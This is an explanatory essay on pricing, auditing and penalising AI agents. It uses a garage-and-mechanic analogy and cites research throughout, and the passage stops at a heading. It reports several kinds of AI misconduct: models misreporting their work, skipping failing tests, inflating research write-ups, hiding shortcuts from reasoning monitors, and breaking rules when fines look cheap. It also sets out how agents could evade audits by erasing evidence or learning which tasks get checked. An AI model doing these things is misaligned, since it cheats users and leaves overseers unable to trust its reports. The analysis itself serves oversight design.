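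The second test matters because a correct count can include waste. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes a provider that reports a false number from one that adds irrelevant or low-effort text to the reasoning. Publishing the reasoning would expose the false number but not necessarily the padding, just as a mechanic who leaves the old pump in the trunk has not shown that the car needed a new one. A model may also reason for too long even if nobody intended it to, so unnecessary reasoning is weak evidence of fraud.

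*Token Inflation* (2026) reports that dishonest providers can evade both CoIn and the statistical audit of token counts.

### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider can also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Suppose the garage pays $10 per million tokens for a model that costs the provider $8 to run, and a weaker model would cost $2. If the provider uses the weaker model for one request in ten, its average cost falls to $7.40 and its profit rises by 30 per cent, from $2 to $2.60. The garage would have trouble noticing because nine in ten answers would still come from the model it paid for.

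A provider may substitute one model for another without intending to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider might redirect requests to another version of a model when the usual one is busy. The customer still does not get what the provider advertised, but an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell why the provider made the switch.

The best evidence from real services concerns unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at a discount or in countries the developers do not serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested three of them. Of 24 models from these three, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Another three differed substantially from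 the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

An unreliable service can also make a model's answers worse, so the low scores do not prove that the reseller substituted another model. A fingerprint that matches a different model is stronger evidence, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it does not prove which model the reseller used or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

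These resellers also have less to lose than a large provider. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. A customer would struggle to find such a seller, let alone collect a fine. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often established companies substitute models.

Some customers can now check for substitution cheaply. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of 200 answers. The auditor runs a copy of the promised model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings can make all its answers look slightly unusual, so the auditor adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that still look very unusual and suspects substitution if there are too many.

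The researchers tried the test on 26 real services that they treated as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9 per cent of the time. They then mixed in answers from other models. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it almost never did.

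The 200 answers cost less than 16 cents and the test takes a few minutes of computing, whereas the second mechanic's inspection costs $100. However, the auditor needs a copy of the promised model, so the test does not work for models whose developers keep the weights private. Providers might also recognise test questions and use the right model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests secure hardware that could prove which model produced an answer, but providers would have to agree to install it.

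### Paying for the result

A customer who pays for results has less need to know which model the provider used or how many tokens it produced. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that gives the agent a fixed share of the value of its work. The agent chooses the model and how many tokens to use, while the principal sees only the quality of the result.

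In their model, the first tokens improve the work a lot and later ones improve it less. With x tokens, its value is

M × (1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the most the work could be worth and k is how quickly quality improves. If each token costs the agent c and it receives a share α of the value, it keeps adding tokens until its share of the next improvement no longer covers their cost. It produces nothing unless α is greater than a threshold, τ = c/(Mk). Above the threshold, the value of the work comes to M × (1 − τ/α).

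The principal keeps 1 − α of that. A larger α encourages better work but leaves less for the principal. If only one model is available, the best compromise is α = √τ, so for a threshold τ of 0.04, the best share is 20 per cent. The table shows the results if perfect work would be worth $100 to the garage.

| Agent's share | Value of the work | Agent receives | Garage keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 | $6 | $54 |
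| 20% | $80 | $16 | $64 |
| 40% | $90 | $36 | $54 |

At a 20 per cent share, the agent spends about $6 on tokens, and the two sides together gain about $74. A garage that ran the model itself at the same cost would gain about $83. The difference of about $9 is an agency cost that remains even though the garage has chosen the best share.

An agent that can choose between two models may need a larger share before the better one is worth using for it. Sreenivas and Larson tested this with two small models and a set of mathematics problems. Their theory predicted that the agent would switch to the better model when its share reached about 37 per cent, and a simple learning program switched at 41 per cent. The principal must then decide whether the improvement is worth the larger share.

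Such a contract removes the gain from padding, since extra tokens cost the agent money and earn it nothing unless they improve the work. But the principal must be able to measure quality, and the main version of the model assumes that measurement is free. That is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but a garage that cannot tell whether a repair estimate is right has no quality score to base the payment on. The garage could also claim that good work was poor in order to pay less, so the provider would want a measurement that both sides trust.

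### Language models as sellers

Language models can also take the mechanic's place. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both sellers and customers in a one-round version of the market that Dulleck and colleagues had tested with students. Unless sellers were liable for solving the problem, no AI customer bought anything, and the AI sellers consistently planned to cheat. When people played the customers, they were generally less willing to buy from AI sellers than from human ones, but the AI sellers still earned more, at the customers' expense.

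Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added a version with 16 rounds. AI customers learned to buy once prices fell far enough, but gave little weight to which service earned the seller more. When there was no liability or verifiability and customers could not recognise sellers, AI sellers without a stated goal planned to undertreat almost every customer with a serious problem, while the students had undertreated 73 per cent. Verifiability did not make the AI sellers honest either, and they achieved only 9 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 34 per cent for the students.

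One instruction changed this behaviour far more than verifiability did. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise the combined earnings of seller and customer, undertreatment fell to about 6 per cent. But these sellers charged so little that they lost money, which a real business could not keep doing.

The researchers had told the models to act as participants and find a strategy, so the results may not show how a model would behave if a garage used it to advise real customers. The results do suggest that the business writing the instructions has a lot of control over how honest the model is.

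A customer would therefore want to see those instructions. Erlei let people playing the sellers delegate their decisions to a model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise combined earnings. When customers could see the goal, these sellers won business from selfish ones, and the market worked better than one with only human sellers. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. Customers in the experiment could rely on what they saw, but a real garage could publish one instruction and give its model another.

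### AI agents that spend more for richer users

An AI agent can also cost its user money even when nobody has told it to sell anything. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to invented users. The models could read the user's profile or email, and they chose from the same options for every user. Eight of them systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to less wealthy users who made the same request. The gap was largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

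Some of this may be good service, since richer people may prefer a more comfortable flight. That explanation is much weaker when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, although the cheapest flight on the list cost $91. For Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the gap was only about $20. The agents seldom mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

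Neither the agents nor their providers earned a commission in these trials, so a user who checked only for hidden commissions would miss the overspending.

Hiding the user's financial details from the agent almost eliminated the gap in flight prices for the more capable models. Hiding other details did not, and sometimes widened gaps. Hiding employment information from GPT-5.5 raised its insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Even without a profile, agents could also work out from emails who was wealthy.

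A firm price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models. Priyanshu and colleagues set the limit low enough to rule out three-quarters of the options. In the experiment with computer shops, customers who mentioned a €200 limit were charged more, but that limit was far above the usual bill. A car owner who asks an AI agent to find a garage should therefore set a limit close to the lowest price she has seen, and not give the agent access to her bank statements or email.

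## Deciding when an AI agent's work is worth checking

A price limit stops an AI agent from overspending, but not from doing the job badly. Suppose the garage wants a small program that orders parts when stocks run low. A programmer would write it for $400, and an AI agent would write it for $20. Nobody at the garage can tell whether the agent's program is sound, but the programmer will review it for $120. That review costs six times as much as the agent's work, whereas the second mechanic's inspection cost a quarter as much as the major repair.

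### Why a review can cost more than the work

An AI agent can produce cheap work faster than a person can check it. If each review takes two hours, a programmer who spends ten hours a week on reviews can check five programs, and an agent can easily write more than that in a week.

Software teams already face this problem. Developers usually review one another's proposed changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a shared program. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent estimated spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 per cent of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

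*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent. Throughout that period, reviewers checked about 80 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent.

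A reviewer must also work out what a programmer learns while writing the code, such as why each part is there. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 per cent of developers said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15 per cent disagreed. An agent's record of its own steps is of limited help. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that these records list events in order without relating them to what the user asked for, so the user has to reconstruct the connection.

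Fluent writing makes gaps in an agent's work harder to spot. A mechanic who has not found the fault may hesitate when the owner questions him, but an agent's report can read just as smoothly when part of the work is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some reviewers seem to have become more careful. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each took. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up by about one place on average and writing feedback moved down, though the rankings do not show whether total time rose.

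### When a review pays for itself

Suppose 15 per cent of the agent's programs are faulty. The programmer's review catches 90 per cent of the faults, and each one it catches costs $400 because the programmer then writes the program from scratch. Call the harm from a fault that nobody catches H. The average cost of a program is

without review: $20 + 15% × H

with review: $20 + $120 + 13.5% × $400 + 1.5% × H = $194 + 1.5% × H.

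The two are equal when H is about $1,290. Below that, the garage should use the agent's work unchecked. The figure is so high because the programmer has to review more than seven programs, at a total cost of about $890, to find one fault, and then charges $400 to put it right. In general,

break-even harm = cost of redoing the work + cost of a review / (share of work that is faulty × share of faults caught).

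If the worst the program can do is order $300 of surplus air filters, a review is a waste of money. If it could order the wrong brake parts for a customer's fleet of vans and cost the garage $5,000, the average cost is $770 without a review and $269 with one.

For very harmful faults, the garage may do better without the agent. If the programmer never makes mistakes, paying $400 for a handwritten program is cheapest once a fault costs more than about $13,700. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, likewise expect that the cost of monitoring may sometimes make a person cheaper than an AI agent for high-consequence work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own. But programmers do make mistakes, and if 1.5 per cent of handwritten programs were faulty too, the agent with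 a review would always be cheaper.

A better agent makes reviews less worthwhile. If only 5 per cent of its programs were faulty, the break-even harm would rise to about $3,070.

Random checks are also less useful here than they were with the mechanic. Inspecting 20 per cent of his bills could stop him from overcharging on any of them, because he did not know which ones the owner would inspect. If the agent's faults are mistakes rather than choices, reviewing 20 per cent of its programs will catch at most 20 per cent of the faults.

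Reviewing a sample still gives a good estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, provided the garage counts faults before anyone corrects them. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) uses the term "masking" for what happens when people judge an agent by its corrected work. After reviews, 98.5 per cent of the garage's programs are sound, and a manager who sees only the reviewed programs may decide that the reviews are unnecessary, even though ten times as many faults would get through without them.

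Azevedo also gives a formula for how much of an agent's work someone must review to reach a quality target. If the garage wants 95 per cent of its programs to be sound, the reviews must remove 10 faults from every 100 programs. Reviewing all 100 would remove 13.5, so the garage has to review about 74 per cent of them.

### Work that is cheap to check

Tomašev and colleagues recommend considering, before delegating a task, how hard its result will be to verify. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to verify. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone trusts the agent. A person still has to confirm that the agent proved the statement they wanted.

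Automatic tests do something similar for ordinary programs. The garage could list 200 situations, such as a supplier running out of stock, with the correct order for each, and run the program on all of them for almost nothing. Suppose these tests catch two-thirds of the faults. They are worth running if a fault would do more harm than the $400 it costs to fix. They also make the programmer's review less worthwhile, because fewer faults remain. The garage should pay for a review of programs that pass only if a missed fault would cost more than about $2,800.

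Tests protect the garage only if the agent cannot change them. One user in the study by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Even unaltered tests cover only what their author thought of, yet Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

Work that the garage can undo needs less checking because mistakes in it do less harm. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. Similarly, the garage could let the program prepare orders without checks and have an employee approve each one before it goes to the supplier. That works for a few orders a day, but an employee who has to approve hundreds will probably stop reading them.

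### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Open-ended work has no such tests, so an expert has to judge it. Epoch AI, a research group, has had AI models do some of its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard in the November round, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high place on such an index therefore doesn't prove that a model's work is sound.

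In the October round, the best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent, which is the share of the grading criteria they met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, so in the garage's terms, all of the work was faulty. An agent like that can still save money, but only if correcting its draft costs less than $260, which is what remains of the programmer's $400 after paying for the agent and the review.

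Some of the mistakes were hard to see in the finished work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed this finding.

The models did better when Epoch could define the task clearly. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A chart is also quick to check, since an employee who knows the data can often see at a glance that something is wrong.

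A second Epoch project, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether models could do a whole piece of research. Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

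Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by luck. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, but they conclude that a person would need to check all of a model's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

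### The failures that users report

Mittal and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about programming or AI, and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories.

The most common complaint, at 15 per cent, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction accounted for 13 per cent, departing from the expected course or an agreed plan for 12 per cent, and reporting actions the agent had not taken for 10 per cent. One agent reported updating 15 files when it had updated 14. One user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work.

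These figures measure what people complain about, not how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures those users had encountered most often differed from the ones most reported on Reddit. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

Each participant read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each would be. People expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the 23 categories. Bypassing a security control ranked among the most serious. Some of this pattern may reflect fear of the unfamiliar, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. The survey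 did not test whether people could notice the failures in practice.

If the pattern is real, the break-even calculation makes reviews look safer than they are. A review that catches 90 per cent of all faults might catch only 30 per cent of the most expensive ones. Seven in ten of those would then reach the garage's customers, instead of one in ten.

One participant responded by reading the full list of changes each time and ignoring the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the software around an agent should supply its own evidence, such as screenshots or a short video replay. Like the old part in the trunk, a screenshot can show that work was done, but not that it was the right work.

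### Reviewers who lose the skill to review

The programmer can review the agent's work because they have spent years writing programs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on agents erodes this skill, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed that automation leaves operators out of practice when they most need to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that those who no longer do the work forget how to do it. Newcomers may never learn how to do it. Of the developers who answered a question about this from Newman and colleagues, half agreed that reviewing code had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28 per cent disagreed. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which a model trained on what tired reviewers approve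 could learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

Much of their evidence comes from essay writing, people's own accounts and older kinds of automation, so it gives little idea of how quickly people get worse at reviewing AI agents' work. But the decline would not have to be large to matter. If the programmer's reviews caught 60 per cent of faults instead of 90, four times as many would get through.

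Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people supervising an agent have to follow a plan while the agent carries it out, rather than judge a finished page as search engine users do. A survey by Mittal and colleagues gives the objection some support. People who had experienced a failure said they found it easier to notice, although they may simply have been more confident.

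Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks, rotate between tasks and write down their own view before they see the agent's. These remedies cost money. If the programmer wrote one program in ten by hand, the average cost of a program would rise by about $21, not counting the harm from missed faults. When a missed fault costs $5,000, the extra $21 is worth paying even if this practice keeps the share of faults caught only five percentage points higher than it would otherwise be.

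### AI systems as reviewers

The garage could instead have a second AI system review the first one's work. Suppose this AI reviewer costs $5 a program and flags 60 per cent of the faulty programs and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The programmer reviews only the flagged programs and still recognises 90 per cent of the faults among them. The table shows the average cost per program, including the harm from missed faults and assuming that the programmer's own programs have no faults.

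| Harm from a missed fault | No review | AI reviewer first, then the programmer | Programmer reviews everything | Programmer writes the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $95 | $113 | $202 | $400 |
| $1,500 | $245 | $182 | $217 | $400 |
| $5,000 | $770 | $423 | $269 | $400 |
| $20,000 | $3,020 | $1,458 | $494 | $400 |

The AI reviewer is the cheapest choice when a missed fault costs between about $720 and $2,140. Above that, it misses too much.

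Some organisations apply a single rule to all their agents' work. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, require a person to review every change. On the garage's figures, StrongDM's rule would be too lax for the brake parts, and Debian's would be too strict for the air filters.

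AI reviewers are already common. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests in a large set from GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. It is less clear that AI reviewers save people time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. The busiest developers may have been the most likely to try it, which would hide a real benefit. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers get an AI review and address its comments before submitting their work, so that the human reviewer sees a better draft.

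An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, and two copies of the same model may well do so. Thirty-three of the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected were about agents that rated their own work too favourably. If the garage's AI reviewer tended to miss the same faults as the agent and flagged only 20 per cent of the faulty programs, it would be worth using only when a missed fault cost between about $1,100 and $1,340.

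Adding a third AI system to check the second would raise the same question. The garage can avoid this by testing the reviewer on faults the garage already knows about, as Schneider tested garages with a loose battery cable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors to test human reviewers. The programmer could put one fault in each of 50 sound programs and pay $250 to have the AI reviewer check them. If it flagged only ten, the garage would know not to rely on it. Even if it flagged 45, the garage should be a little cautious, because the faults a programmer thinks of planting may be easier to find than the ones an agent makes.

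## Penalising the AI agent itself

An AI agent has no savings, job or licence that a garage could threaten to take away if it catches the agent cheating. The garage can stop using the agent or write a threat into the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The provider has more options. It can give the model a low score in training whenever it cheats, retrain it after complaints, or withdraw it from service.

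A fine changes what the mechanic expects to lose, but not his character. Training changes the model itself, by adjusting its internal numbers to make low-scoring behaviour less likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws a similar contrast between training and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know things the designer does not. Mechanism design takes people's preferences as given and tries to make honesty serve their interests, while training can shape a model's preferences.

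*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes two ways a model might come to respond to penalties. It might understand the consequences of its behaviour and choose accordingly, as the mechanic does. Or providers might repeatedly retrain or remove models they catch misbehaving, so that the only misbehaviour left is the kind they fail to catch. Retraining and removal work even on a model that understands nothing about penalties, whereas a threat in a prompt does not work on such a model because it doesn't change the model's weights.

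### Threats and promises in the prompt

Promising a model an outcome it appears to prefer does not seem to make it work harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

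| What the prompt added | Compared with | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well because the competition mattered | No plea | 76.8% |
| A statement that the model was "world-class" | A statement that it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better or worse work, but the promised outcome made almost no difference to how well they did. The promises concerned the lives of people or animals, or public policy, so the experiment does not show how a model would respond to a threat against itself.

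Evidence on threats and money is thinner. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), one small model scored slightly worse when the prompt offered it money, and a prompt about losing money made no significant difference. Both prompts led the model to rate its own motivation higher than usual before the task, but its rating after the task was lower than usual when the prompt had offered money. By contrast, in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, seemed to do better on a physics task when the prompt claimed that the survival of humanity was at stake. That prompt also told the model that the task was important, much as Zhou and Ackerman's plea did, so the improvement may not have come from the threat.

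Incentives can backfire. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested whether messages from people could pressure AI agents into changing their estimates in a financial audit. The agents gave in in 194 of 1,484 trials when the message included a neutral sentence, but in only 52 of 1,484 when it hinted at a career benefit. Most studies of human auditors find that such offers make them more likely to give in. The models seem to have treated a hint of employment as a threat to the auditor's independence, as the profession's ethics code does.

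Mentioning a fine can also make a model less obedient. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models obeyed it every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve models became less obedient, while the other five still complied every time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 per cent compliance to 34, and its Gemma 4 31B from 100 to 48.

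The company, not the model, would have paid the fine, and breaking the rule would have saved the company $2,400 for certain, so a model that compares costs as Becker's offender does would break it. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of day-care centres, in which parents were late to collect their children more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. But the models did not calculate consistently. When told that certification was optional but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18 per cent of the time, although the fine made that the cheaper choice on average.

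These studies mostly tested consequences that were stated but never applied. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared such statements with incentives built into a task's scoring, such as an expected penalty subtracted in a bargaining game, and found that the statements alone appeared to have no effect. A garage that wants more careful work from an AI agent should therefore ask for it plainly, state its rules as commands, and leave small fines out of the prompt.

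Even a penalty that is imposed may fail if the agent does not treat it as a loss. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes against one another. Over five runs, they committed 191 crimes in the baseline version, and 267 and 260 in two versions that punished offenders after victims reported them. When the software blocked crimes outright, there were none. One agent, whose instructions asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of the crimes, and it reasoned that a report was more conflict. The other agents' crimes fell from 39 in the baseline to 18 and 9 in the versions with punishment. This suggests some deterrence, but victims reported at most 16 per cent of crimes in those two versions, so the simulation barely tested the effect of punishment.

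### A penalty with no wealth limit

Gans and Holden study an agent that understands how its provider audits and scores it. The agent can do a task in the authorised way or in an unauthorised way that earns more, and it can put effort into hiding what it did. The provider chooses how often to audit and how large a penalty to subtract from the agent's score.

If cheating gains the agent 10 points and the penalty is 1,000 points, including the loss of that gain, auditing 1 per cent of tasks is enough to deter cheating, because 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. The mechanic in the earlier example could lose only $1,500, so the owner had to inspect 20 per cent of his bills to deter a $300 overcharge. A provider faces no such limit on the penalty, so it could raise it to 100,000 points and audit one task in 10,000. It also does not have to compensate the agent for the risk of a huge penalty, as a garage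 owner might have to compensate an honest mechanic.

As with the mechanic, the calculation changes if the agent can hide what it did. The provider must take the agent's gain, subtract the points the agent spends on hiding, and divide the result by the penalty multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes the agent. Suppose the agent can spend 3 points to halve that chance, or 4 points to erase all the evidence.

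| What the agent does | Gain after the cost of hiding | Chance that an audit exposes it | Audit rate that deters it, penalty of 1,000 | Audit rate that deters it, penalty of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 10 | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Spends 3 to halve the chance | 7 | 50% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| Spends 4 to erase the evidence | 6 | 0% | None | None |

An agent that can erase the evidence gains 6 points no matter how often the provider audits or how large the penalty is. A larger penalty helps only if some evidence survives.

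As with the mechanic who swapped spark plugs, more auditing can also make the remaining cheating harder to catch. Suppose the agent can halve the chance of exposure but cannot erase the evidence. At an audit rate of 0.5 per cent and a penalty of 1,000, it earns an average of 5 points by cheating openly and 4.5 by hiding, so it cheats openly and the provider catches 0.5 per cent of its cheating. If the provider raises the audit rate to 0.8 per cent, open cheating earns 2 points and hidden cheating earns 3, so the agent hides its cheating and the provider catches only 0.4 per cent of it.

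Hiding may also cost an AI agent less than it costs a person because, as Gans and Holden point out, the agent can use the provider's own computing power to do it. If the agent could halve its chance of exposure at no cost, the provider would need an audit rate of 2 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent.

### When the agent can find out about the audit

Rare audits also fail if the agent can learn beforehand which tasks the provider will check. Suppose finding out lowers its reward by 2 points per task. The agent then behaves well on the audited tasks and cheats on the others. At a 1 per cent audit rate, it gains 10 points on 99 per cent of tasks, for an average net gain of 7.9 points per task. It is never penalised, so raising the penalty has no effect. The provider would have to audit 80 per cent of tasks before this strategy stopped yielding a net gain. A simple remedy is to choose which tasks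 to audit only after the agent has finished them.

Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn about the audit in advance, and the provider can make the penalty larger than the reward for the task. They apply these conditions to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of another company's systems. They find that the evidence survived but the other two conditions failed.

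The size of the penalty matters most on tasks that the agent cannot complete honestly. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if it appears to succeed at such a task, and nothing if it stops or if an audit catches it cheating. Even if the provider audits 90 per cent of tasks, the agent earns an average of 1 point by cheating and none by stopping, because being caught leaves it no worse off than if it had stopped.

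The provider could give the agent credit for stopping and admitting that it cannot do the task. One point would be enough at that audit rate, and 5 points would be enough if the provider audited half of the tasks. Credit for stopping also works when the agent can erase the evidence. The agent then gains 6 points from cheating, after subtracting what it loses by hiding the evidence, so a credit of 6 removes the gain without any penalty.

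But generous credit might encourage an agent to give up too easily. If honest success earns 10 points and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of it, trying earns an average of 5 points. An agent that receives 6 for stopping would not try. The provider could lower the credit if it made the agent lose more points by hiding or removed some opportunities to hide. If the agent lost 8 points by erasing the evidence instead of 4, a credit of 2 would be enough.

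An agent that has already cheated may think it has nothing more to lose, like Stigler's thief. Leniency for confessing does not always solve this, because a fine large enough to deter the first offence may be too large to encourage a confession. Gans and Holden suggest a separate penalty for carrying on after a breach. The provider can make this penalty as large as necessary if it is hard enough for the agent to continue without leaving evidence.

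All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds and compares its average scores correctly. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action a model prefers. If a provider writes "minus 1,000" into its scoring, the model may not treat that as a hundred times worse than losing 10 points, especially since some training methods rescale or cap extreme scores.

Rare penalties are a particular problem if the model learns from experience alone. If it cheats 100 times during training and the provider audits 1 per cent of tasks, there is a 37 per cent chance that no audit catches it. Training would then have rewarded all 100 instances, and the 1,000-point penalty would have had no effect. A provider that relies on this kind of learning should audit much more than 1 per cent of tasks during training, even though that reduces the saving.

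### Google's accidental penalty

Developers look for signs of cheating by reading a model's written reasoning or having another model read it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning, and so fell on the evidence of misconduct instead of the misconduct itself.

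Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent during training. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

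In a comparable run after Google stopped the reasoning from affecting the score, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But the run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

If mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning lowers a model's score, training will favour reasoning that omits the shortcut, whether or not the model still takes it. This can happen even if the model does not fear penalties or plan to deceive anyone. Gans and Holden reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that the agent hides its cheating because it has worked out that it benefits from doing so.

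OpenAI had considered the same kind of penalty deliberately. *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the written reasoning in the training score can produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure is light. Bergemann and colleagues cite research showing that, with more pressure, a model can learn to hide its intentions and continue cheating. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A provider that follows this policy can still penalise shortcuts in the finished work, but only if it can recognise them there.

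### Rewarding an agent for showing its ability

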